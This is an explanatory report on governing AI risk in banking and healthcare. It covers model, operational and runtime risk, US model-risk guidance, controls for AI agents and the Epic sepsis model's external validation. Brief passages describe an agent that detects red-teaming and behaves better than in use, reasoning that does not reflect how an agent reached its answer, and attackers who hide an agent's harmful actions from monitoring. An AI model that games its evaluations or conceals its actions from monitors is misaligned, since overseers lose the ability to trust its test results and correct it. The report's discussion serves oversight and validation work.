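# Model-level, organisational and runtime risk in the governance of AI systems

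## The three categories of risk and the question each one asks

AI governance is the work of deciding who may use an AI system, for what purpose and with which checks, and of answering for the results. Much of this work is sorting what can go wrong, because different failures require different people and evidence. One common scheme has three categories. Model-level risk is the risk that a model's outputs are wrong, were not properly tested for the use at hand, or have become less accurate. Organisational risk is the risk that the people, processes, suppliers or recovery arrangements around the system fail. Runtime risk is the risk that a system in operation takes an action it should not have taken at that time, with that authority and in those circumstances.

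The question for model-level risk is whether the model's output is right for this use, and whether it is still right. For organisational risk, the questions are who is responsible and whether the organisation can notice trouble, cope with it and recover. For runtime risk, the question is whether this action should happen now, on this authority and in these circumstances. Much of the vocabulary comes from banking, where supervisors have been writing about model risk and operational risk for longer than anyone else.

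An invented example illustrates all three categories. A clothing retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a jacket arrived torn and attaches a photograph. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the refund policy and, if the claim passes, instructs the payment system to return the money. In one month, three things go wrong. The agent approves a series of claims for jackets that customers had worn and torn themselves. Monitoring software raises alerts about the volume of refunds, but the alerts go to the mailbox of a team that the retailer has disbanded. One customer with a valid claim is refunded twice. The agent approved her refund at 10:00, a call-centre employee refunded her by hand at 10:05, and the agent's payment still went out at 10:10, based on the 10:00 approval.

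### Model-level risk

The worn jackets are a model-level failure, which banks call model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences associated with models", including the consequences of decisions people base on a model's output. The guidance covers statistical models and excludes generative and agentic AI, but consultants and practitioners borrow its terms for both.

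The definition covers misuse as well as calculation errors. The Federal Reserve points out that a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high model risk if people misapply it. Suppose the retailer built its agent for clothing and then opened a marketplace for second-hand phones. Nobody would know how well the agent judges cracked screens, though it may still judge torn seams as well as before.

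The main defence is validation, which means testing whether the model works for its intended use and where it stops working. Preferably, the testers are people who did not build the model. For the refund agent, a validator might run the agent on a thousand past claims settled by experienced staff and closely examine the kinds of claim where the agent and staff disagree. Validation normally happens before first use. The Federal Reserve allows for a bank to start using a model earlier in urgent cases, but expects closer attention to the model's limits in the meantime.

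The second half of the question, whether the output is *still* right, is needed because of drift, in which a once adequate model becomes less accurate because the data change or the relation between data and outcome changes. If the agent is right on 97% of clothing claims and 80% of phone claims, and the data change so that phone claims grow to half of the total, its overall accuracy falls to 88.5%, although nobody has touched the model. The relation between data and outcome changes if fraudsters then learn which sort of photograph gets a claim through, because the same photograph is no longer good evidence of a torn jacket. The remedy is to monitor the model for as long as it is in use and to compare its outputs with what later turned out to be true, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis.

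Developers do much of the testing, but someone else should make the final judgement. The Federal Reserve uses "effective challenge" to mean critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get a model changed. These experts rely on test results and the record of outcomes, but that evidence can be weaker than it looks. For example, a retailer seldom knows for certain whether a jacket left the warehouse torn, so a validator may be measuring the model's agreement with staff rather than its accuracy.

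Michael Hsu, acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, until February 2025, argued in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that standard validation techniques do not carry over to generative models, because these models can do so much more than they were built to do. He favours "evals", which serve the same purpose as validation but use sets of changing tests to measure how a deployed application performs, including how often it states falsehoods.

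### Organisational risk

The monitoring worked, but the alerts went unread because no one was there to act on them. This failure had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's judgement. Banks treat failures of this kind as operational risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, defines this in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023) as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk, and it directly affects how much capital a bank must hold.

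A related idea, operational resilience, is an organisation's ability to keep its important services running through a disruption and to recover from it. The Basel Committee's guidelines on the subject, *Operational risk* (2026), tell banks to assume that disruptions will occur and to settle in advance how much disruption they can accept under severe but plausible scenarios. The retailer would have to decide, for instance, how many days its customers can go without refunds if the language model's supplier has an outage, and check whether it still has enough staff who know how to settle claims by hand.

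Organisations have to keep answering this question, because staff leave, suppliers change their terms and teams merge. Managers answer it first, and the board is accountable for them. The evidence includes a named owner for each system and each alert, records of past incidents and how long they lasted, reports of controls that failed, and the results of a recovery exercise that somebody actually ran. An organisation chart is weaker evidence, since the retailer's chart may well have shown an owner for those alerts long after the team had gone.

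Banks divide this work among three lines of defence. The first is the business unit that runs an activity, which identifies the risks, sets up the controls and reports what goes wrong. The second is an independent risk function, which forms its own view of the same risks and challenges the business unit. The third, usually internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. In the retailer's case, the customer-service department should have made someone responsible for the alerts, the risk function should have asked who read them, and an auditor should have checked that the risk function had asked.

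The scheme also provides the independent validators needed for model-level risk. In *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a March 2026 guide for banks from IBM's regulatory consultancy, IBM Promontory, the first line builds and operates AI systems, the second validates and challenges them, and the third audits. Hsu is less sure that the lines fit. He asks who the first and second lines are when a bank adopts an AI coding tool to rework its old software, and at what point testing needs to be independent, but he leaves both questions open.

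### Runtime risk

In the double payment case, the claim was valid and the agent judged it correctly. Even an attentive owner of the alerts would probably have missed the extra refund, since it barely changes the daily total. The fault lies in the ten minutes between approval and payment. No accuracy test on past claims would have exposed it, because in such a test nothing changes between the judgement and the payment.

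Failures like this have become more pressing as AI agents have spread. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out through software tools. Each instruction it sends to another program is a tool call, which might query a database, make a payment or delete a file. Its execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far in a task. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts agents with older models by noting that their "outputs are actions, not estimates". A credit model produces a number for a person or another system to use, whereas the refund agent has already moved money out of the account by the time it finishes.

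The runtime question comes up again at every action that matters. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) word it as "may this action proceed in the case as it stands now?" In their main example, an insurer's agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Paying on the earlier approval would now be wrong, even though it was valid when the agent gave it.

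The phrase "on this authority" also needs care, because Bhadane and colleagues distinguish the technical right to use a tool from the standing to make a particular decision. In another of their examples, a junior underwriter can use the system that approves policies, but under the company's rules only a senior colleague may approve one for a property insured for $8.2 million. Similarly, the refund agent might hold payment credentials that work for any sum, while the retailer's policy lets it decide claims only up to €200.

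A sequence of actions can break the rules even when each action is allowed on its own. For example, twelve refunds of €190 to one customer in an afternoon each fall under the limit. For this reason, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes the execution path the central object of control. Its policies take in the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and return a probability that the action would break the rules. *MI9* (2025), an earlier proposal, also ties "runtime risks" to sequences of behaviour, such as a chain of tool calls that skips a required step.

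When a question arises thousands of times a day, software mostly answers it by applying rules that people wrote beforehand. People can also take part directly in two ways. A human in the loop approves an output or action before it takes effect, as when a supervisor signs off every refund above €200. A human on the loop watches the system work and has the authority and practical means to intervene, for example by suspending all refunds when the numbers look odd. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) argues that agents work too fast for anyone to review every action, so people increasingly set the limits within which an agent works instead of reviewing individual outputs. IBM sells to this market, but others with less at stake have reached similar views. *Agent Risk Management*, a blog post by the practitioner quintona, recommends keeping human approval for the points where authority, uncertainty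 and consequence justify it.

Neither arrangement solves the problem, because an approval can become outdated whether a person or a machine gives it. If a supervisor had approved the jacket refund at 10:00, her decision would have been correct at the time, but the customer would still have received the refund twice.

The evidence that counts at runtime is a record, made at the moment of action, of the facts on file, the rule in force and the authority behind the step. A reviewer can use it to establish whether the required documents were present, where each fact came from and whether the facts agreed. Bhadane and colleagues concede that their controller cannot establish whether a well-supported assessment is substantively correct, and it passes that question to a reviewer. If the customer had faked the photograph of the tear, a check that found a photograph, a real order and no earlier refund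 would have let the payment through. Whether the assessment is correct is a model-level question, which a runtime check does not answer. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes verifying that the real-world conditions for an action hold, but concedes a similar gap, since an agent could still break a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate.

### Unsettled names and overlapping categories

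Model risk and operational risk have official definitions, but the runtime category does not even have an agreed name. IBM Promontory calls it "AI Deployment Risk" and separates it from model risk because such failures appear within minutes or hours, depend on conditions that an isolated model test does not reproduce, and need constant monitoring. Its category is broader than runtime risk as defined above because it also includes problems such as slow responses and supplier outages. The trade publication GRC Report's *Agentic AI Needs an Operational Firewall* uses "runtime risk", while OODA Loop's *From Model Risk to Action Risk* uses "action risk". *CAVA* (2026), a technical proposal, uses "runtime action risk" and classifies actions by their consequences, with refunds in the same class as charges and transfers. Another label is "execution risk", and in *The risk of an AI system*, a contributor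 to the European Commission's Futurium forum writes of "execution governance". The word "execution" can cause confusion in banks, which already use it to mean carrying out transactions and record losses under it.

The categories overlap in their definitions as well as their names. The Basel definition of operational risk includes failed "systems", and an AI model is a system. On a plain reading, a model that gives wrong answers and an agent that makes the same payment twice are both operational risks, so the three categories nest inside one another. The Basel Committee allows a bank to flag, in its list of operational risks, the exposures that partly or wholly represent model risk.

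European law provides a detailed example of this nesting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1167 supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) requires banks to classify their operational losses under seven types of event, with finer categories beneath them. One category covers errors in a model's design or assumptions, and the regulation adds that errors due to an AI component could fall under model risk. Using a correct model in the wrong context falls into a different category, under a different type of event. Failures to process a transaction correctly fall into a third, which also covers typing mistakes. Each loss can go in only one category, but the bank must also attach labels such as "model risk" or "third-party risk" to each loss, and one loss can have several labels. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational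 risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026), the regulation took effect on 23 September 2026.

A bank would probably record the refunds for worn jackets as model error and the double payment as a processing failure. It would not record the unread alerts separately, because they caused no loss directly and only let other losses grow.

Sources disagree about whether runtime risk should be a separate category. IBM's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* treats agents as both a model risk and an operational risk and recommends against a parallel system of governance for them, and a US bank regulator has declined to make AI its own risk category. By contrast, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has consulted on a report that covers "the distinct risks of agentic systems" as well as model risk, technology risk and dependence on suppliers,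 according to a summary by AIUC, one of the respondents.

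## US bank guidance on model risk, from 2011 to 2026

Model-level risk has the most detailed written framework of the three categories, and US bank regulators wrote most of it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models of every kind, usually called SR 11-7, its number in the Federal Reserve's series of Supervision and Regulation letters. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which contains the definition of model risk given earlier. The OCC announced the change to the banks it supervises in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew its 1997 guidance at the same time.

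### Errors, misuse and effective challenge

SR 11-7 identified two sources of model risk: fundamental errors that make a model's outputs inaccurate, and the wrong use of a sound model. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a statistical model. If a programmer has fed monthly income into a field meant for annual income, all the scores are wrong and someone has to repair the model. If the bank built the model on data from salaried employees and a branch starts scoring café owners with it, the model may not need repair, but the branch has to stop or someone has to test the model on café owners first.

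*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes the 2011 guidance as based on the premise that every model is wrong in ways its builders cannot fully see, and that the institution bears the consequences. A bank therefore cannot eliminate model risk, but has to identify, measure, monitor and control it as it does other risks.

SR 11-7 already included effective challenge, or critical review by experts. In Nagaraj and Lee's summary, reviewers under the 2011 guidance should have competence, incentive and influence, and a review that lacks any one of these loses its value. For example, a validator whose bonus depends on loan volume has little incentive to find fault with the model that approves the loans. If the lending department can ignore a validator's reports, the validator has no influence, however good the reports are.

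The 2026 guidance keeps the idea but replaces the older text's criterion of incentive with independence. The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This seems to allow a qualified colleague from another team to validate models in place of a separate validation department, though the agencies still warn about conflicting incentives between developers and validators.

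The 2026 guidance also narrows the definition of model risk, from the "adverse consequences" of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs in the 2011 text to adverse *financial* consequences. If a faulty model wrongly refuses an applicant, the harm to the applicant counts as model risk, on a literal reading, only if the bank loses money, for example through lost business or a fine.

### What counts as a model, and how much it matters

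An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A bank with $60 billion in assets uses statistical software to decide personal loan applications. The software uses an applicant's income, existing debts and record of missed payments to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The bank lends if the estimate is below 8%.

This software is a model under the guidance because it is a "complex quantitative method" that uses statistical theory to turn data into an estimate. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's monthly debts. They also exclude rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as a fixed rule that rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy. This holds even if the rule rejects more people than the model does.

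The bank then considers how much could go wrong with the model itself, which the guidance calls inherent risk. This risk grows with the model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and the weaknesses of its data. A well-known weakness in credit scoring is that the bank has repayment data only for the people it lent to, so the model's estimates for people like those it refused are partly guesswork.

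A model's materiality reflects how much the bank relies on it, and is separate from its inherent risk. Materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much weight the model's output carries in the bank's decisions, which the bank might measure here by the $3 billion of loans the model has approved. Purpose is what the output is used for. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if it helps the bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. The overall model risk takes into account both inherent risk and materiality, but the guidance gives no formula for combining the two.

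If the bank used the same software only to choose which customers receive a leaflet about loans, the inherent risk would be unchanged but the materiality would be low. The bank could then limit its oversight to little more than listing the model and monitoring its performance and any signs that its use is becoming more important. The guidance calls for more comprehensive and rigorous oversight when the software is used for lending decisions.

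### Validating the credit-scoring model

Validation has three components in the 2026 guidance: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess conceptual soundness, a validator examines a model's design, assumptions and choice of data. If the developer used only loans made in years without a recession, the validator would ask what happens to the estimates when unemployment rises. The theory behind a machine-learning model with thousands of interacting rules is harder to examine, and the Federal Reserve accepts that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. For example, the validator could build a much simpler scoring model and study the applicants whom the two models score differently.

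Outcomes analysis compares a model's estimates with what happened. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans last year and the model put the average probability of default at 4%. That implies 400 defaults, but the bank counted 620. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 40, so an excess of 220 would be very strong evidence that the model is too optimistic. But defaults are not fully independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. The validator should therefore also ask whether last year was simply a bad year.

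A standard formula in bank regulation calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank loses in a default and by the amount outstanding. With loans of $15,000 and a 60% loss on each default, the expected loss at the predicted default rate of 4% was 0.04 × 0.60 × $15,000, or $360 a loan. At the actual default rate of 6.2%, it was $558. Over 10,000 loans, the bank lost about $2 million more than it had priced in.

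The bank's response should depend on the kind of error. If applicants the model rated riskier did default more often, its ranking is sound and recalibration may be enough. If the ranking has failed too, the bank probably needs to redevelop the model. Until the model is fixed, the bank can apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to the output. Multiplying every estimate by 1.55 would bring the average into line with last year's defaults. With the 8% limit unchanged, the bank would then refuse any applicant whose original estimate was above about 5.2%. The guidance lets each bank decide how large a deviation calls for action.

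The bank needs ongoing monitoring partly because it has to wait a year to learn who defaulted within a year, and by then it has made another year's loans. In the meantime, it can check whether applicants still resemble the people in the original data. For example, if it has started taking applications through a price-comparison website, it may be attracting people whom other lenders have refused. Monitoring should also cover any weaknesses found during development, such as the missing recession years.

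The agencies say that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that users should know a model's limits and supplement its output with other information. For example, a loan officer who knows that the bank has little data on the self-employed can ask a café owner for two years of accounts.

### Several models at once, and models from suppliers

The guidance asks banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when models feed one another or share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose the bank also has models for credit cards and car loans, and all three rely on reports from the same credit bureau. If the bureau changes how it records medical debts, all three may start to underestimate borrowers' risk at the same time. A validator who examines each model separately could judge each error tolerable, even though the bank is making the same mistake in all three. A bank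 needs a good inventory of its models to notice such connections, and the agencies describe a comprehensive inventory as common practice in the industry.

Many banks buy models instead of building them. The vendor section of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, attached to the SR 26-2 letter, applies the same principles to these models, even if the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. The bank, or an outside party working for it, should understand the design and development data as far as possible, validate the model and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. For example, a bank could run a purchased credit-scoring model on several thousand of its own past loans without seeing the code. If the bank asks the vendor to adjust the model for its customers, it should also document and justify the adjustment and evaluate it as part of validation.

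### A framework without enforceable rules

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it, unless they use unusually many or unusually complex models or do business beyond traditional community banking. The OCC had already begun to loosen the old guidance for small banks in 2025 by clarifying that community banks need not validate their models every year.

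The guidance is not binding, even for the largest banks, and the agencies state that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. However, a footnote says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who found that a bank had never validated its credit-scoring model could not object solely because the guidance recommends validation. The examiner would have to show that the omission broke a law or was unsafe or unsound, which is harder to do before losses occur.

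### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The third footnote, which has attracted more attention, explains that the guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so a machine-learning model that estimates defaults gets the same treatment as an older statistical one.

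The guidance can cover only part of a process. If the bank adds a language model that reads payslips and enters each applicant's income into the credit-scoring model, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. But the quality of a model's inputs is part of its inherent risk, so a validator of the scoring model would have good reason to check how often the language model misreads a payslip. If the bank let an AI agent collect the documents, run the scoring model and send the loan offer, only the scoring step would clearly be covered.

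Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the exclusion a clarification in remarks published on 1 May (Federal Reserve, 2026), and said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the previous guidance over time. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that most commentators took the exclusion as a sign that regulators were stepping back. It argues instead that the agencies left these systems out because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework.

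The footnote and examiners' later actions both support the author's reading better. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. Still, SR 26-2 gives banks no guidance on how to validate an agent, and a bank that does it wrong remains answerable for unsafe or unsound practices.

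In April the OCC said that the three agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. An OCC report repeated the plan in the same words, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. No such request appears in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December. Because the agencies planned to issue the request jointly, its absence from the OCC's list means it has probably not come out.

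In September the agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk, which is relevant to models bought from suppliers. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

### Whether agents break the framework

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) raise a more basic objection to applying this framework to agents, whatever the agencies decide about its scope. They argue that model risk management assumes a stable model. Developers, validators and committees each review a model at certain moments. Between reviews, they assume that its internal parameters, kinds of input and kind of output stay the same until somebody records a change. The credit-scoring model fits this assumption well because it remains the model that the validator tested, even if it becomes less accurate as the world changes.

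A bank's inventory normally records a model's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status. The loan agent does not fit this format because each entry can become false without anyone at the bank recording a change. Its purpose can shift if an employee rewrites its instructions outside the usual change controls. Its inputs include whatever documents and outside services it consults during a task, and its output is a series of actions. Its validation can go out of date as soon as the supplier updates the underlying language model.

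Testing is also harder because the agent may take different steps on two identical applications, and a validator sees only the sequences that occur in the test. If the agent hands work to other agents, each may pass its own test without anyone having tested them together. Narayanan and Nagaraj also describe an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. Someone who monitored only the approval rate would miss this change, and an attacker might be able to exploit the new reasons.

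Narayanan and Nagaraj propose an inventory that controls the agents directly. They reject the option of only adding columns to the existing inventory, such as for an agent's tools and the other agents it depends on, because people would still update it at intervals while the facts in it change as the agent works. Under their proposal, an agent without a current validation cannot run. Software compares the agent's instructions with the registered version and suspends the agent if they differ. The agent is also suspended when its language model changes to a new version, until it passes its tests again. If one agent fails a test, every agent that depends on it stops too.

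The paper replaces the guidance's loose notion of materiality with a score: 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tools. Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools term counts an agent's tools, weighted by how much damage they can do, and is capped at 20. A credit-decision agent with full autonomy and the highest impact scores 33.8, above the 28.5 needed for the top tier. An agent that only reads documents scores 9.2 and falls in the lowest tier, even with 60 tools.

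A longer list of tools can by itself raise an agent's tier unless the agent's other scores are low, although the paper claims it never can. With an impact of 5 and an autonomy of 4, an agent without tools scores 12 and falls in the lowest tier. Forty read-only tools would raise its score to 20, past the middle tier's threshold of 15.2.

The evidence for the proposal comes entirely from simulation. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the system on an inventory of 17 imaginary agents. When they made one fail, the system blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running, as its rules require. They also tested the proposed monitor, which converts an agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers and measures how far the numbers have moved from an approved baseline. It caught all seven agents whose numbers the researchers had deliberately shifted and raised no false alarms about the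 rest. The researchers used no language model, so the results show that the arithmetic works but not that real agents drift in this way. They also concede that an agent's written reasoning is not always the reasoning that produced its answer.

The argument is only partly convincing as a criticism of the guidance. Banks already deal with supplier updates, such as when credit bureaus revise their scores, and SR 26-2 already calls for continued monitoring of vendor products and ties the frequency of validation to how often a model changes. A bank could validate a language model again with each new version, provided the supplier announces it. But periodic reviews, however frequent, cannot keep up with the choices an agent makes in the middle of a task.

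### The reply: keep the process, change the measurement

Nagaraj and Lee are more optimistic about the existing framework. They work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in their own names. Nagaraj co-wrote both papers, which differ mainly over how much of the framework to rebuild. Nagaraj and Lee think banks can apply the governance process to agents almost unchanged, but have to change the quantity they measure.

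Much of the process translates easily to AI agents. The model inventory becomes a register of agents, which the bank ranks by how long each works between human checks, whether its actions can be undone, and how much it can reach. The review of conceptual soundness becomes a review of the limits built around the agent. Effective challenge becomes red-teaming, in which independent testers attack the system as an adversary would. The testers still need competence, incentive and influence. A supplier's update triggers a new validation, as it does in the other paper.

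An agent may detect that it is being red-teamed and behave better than it would in use, a problem that validators of credit models never faced. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want tests that closely resemble real work and that the agent has not seen before.

Because agents act, the bank needs to measure how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it, instead of how far an estimate was from the truth. Nagaraj and Lee therefore adapt the credit-loss formula. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by the severity of the harm and by the agent's "blast radius", meaning how much it can reach.

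The probability of harm depends on how long the agent works unchecked. If each step has a probability *h* of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful step in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* at one in a thousand, that is about 1% over ten steps and 9.5% over a hundred. Nagaraj and Lee describe this growth as faster than proportional, but under their formula it is slightly slower than proportional.

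Severity depends on the chance of reversing the harm. Suppose the loan agent has a 1% chance of wrongly paying out the full $50,000 it can access. The bank notices in time in 80% of cases and recovers the money in half of those, so it loses 60% on average. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.60 × $50,000, or $300 per task.

Multiplying three averages in this way can be badly misleading, because an attacker who takes control of the agent worsens all three factors at once. The attacker makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the bank's monitoring and tries to widen the agent's access. In the paper's simulation, treating the factors as independent understated the expected loss by a factor of 2.1. The inputs were illustrative, so the direction of the error is more informative than its size.

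A bigger difference from banking is the role of capital. A bank holds capital to cover losses on bad loans, but capital cannot undo a leak of credit files. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that for irreversible harm only prevention works, such as never giving the agent permission to export the files. Their proof assumes that a human reviewer cannot stop the action before it takes effect. They acknowledge that the conclusion is weaker if the reviewer sometimes can.

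The two papers agree on most practical steps but differ mainly on who or what should act on the inventory. Nagaraj and Lee keep people in charge of a familiar cycle of registration, validation and monitoring, and add triggers for restarting it. Narayanan and Nagaraj think that cycle is too slow for agents and want software to suspend them without waiting for a person. A bank could do both, since people can decide in advance which events should suspend an agent.

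Neither paper solves the data problem, which Nagaraj and Lee call the central empirical obstacle. The validator of the credit-scoring model had 10,000 loans and 620 defaults. Harmful actions by a well-tested agent should be much rarer than defaults. If the bank ran 10,000 independent tasks and saw no harmful action, it could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in 10,000. At a million tasks a year, that rate would still allow about 300 harmful actions a year. This estimate also assumes that next year's tasks will resemble last year's, and a competent attacker will try to make them different.

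## A hospital sepsis model that did worse than its developer reported

A model that predicts sepsis is much easier to test than an AI agent, because a large hospital sees thousands of sepsis cases a year, while validators of AI agents have few harmful actions to learn from. Yet hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. They found that the model did far worse than its developer had reported.

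Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to official US figures cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and starting early saves lives. But the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

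### How hospitals used the model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, and offers the sepsis model with it. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression. It weighted items in a patient's record, added them up and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes and alerted a nurse or doctor if it reached a threshold. The nurse or doctor then decided whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

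Each hospital set its own threshold. Epic recommended a score between 5 and 8. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that an operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6.

Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. The company's documents and related research reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for it.

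The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A model that scores patients at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On Epic's figures, the model would put about 76 to 83 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. The measure covers every possible threshold, so it does not depend on where a hospital sets its alerts.

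### The test at Michigan Medicine

External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the organisations that supplied its development data. Andrew Wong and colleagues did this using the sepsis model's scores for 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021.

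Their definition of sepsis combined two standards. The first was the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The second required a diagnosis code for sepsis together with two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure, all within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%).

The model's area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold of 6, it flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* also reports that 83% of patients without sepsis triggered no alert (the specificity).

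For a nurse, the more useful number is the share of alerts that are correct, known as the positive predictive value. It follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is how common sepsis is. In 1,000 hospitalisations like Michigan's, about 66 patients have sepsis and the model flags 33% of them, or 22. The other 934 do not have sepsis, but the model flags 17% of them, or 159. That makes 181 patients with alerts, of whom 22 have sepsis, or 12%. As a formula:

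Share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] = 0.12

Staff would therefore have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Much of the problem is that sepsis is uncommon. If the model had caught all 66 cases with the same rate of false alarms, only 29% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis.

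MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time, mistaking the area under the curve for accuracy. At the threshold of 6, the model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly, because most patients had no sepsis and triggered no alert. But a system that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly, so accuracy is a poor measure of a model for an uncommon condition.

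The researchers also examined how often the model's alerts could have given doctors new information. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which was 7% of all patients with sepsis and one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

In the University of Michigan's account, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the discrepancy. Epic had identified sepsis cases by their billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when, although doctors miss some cases and notice others late. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis, but he considered its definition of sepsis imprecise and of little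 clinical use.

Kamran and colleagues later measured how much the timing mattered. They evaluated the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. Each time, they stopped counting the model's scores at an earlier point in the patient's stay.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Share of alerts correct |
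|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Judged only on its scores from before the first such order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. About 5% of its alerts were correct, roughly the same as picking patients at random.

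This problem is called label leakage, which means that a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Part of the decline in the last row may instead occur because a patient's record contains fewer test results before anyone suspects sepsis. Whatever the cause, the model was close to useless at Michigan for patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet, and those are the patients a hospital buys it to find.

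A bank's validator would call this a failure of conceptual soundness. Outcomes analysis using Epic's definition of the outcome would not have exposed it.

### Drift as a separate problem

The model could have done worse than Epic reported without drifting, because Epic's choice of target would have inflated its figures from the start. The Michigan study cannot rule out some drift, since the development data ended in 2015 and the test began in late 2018.

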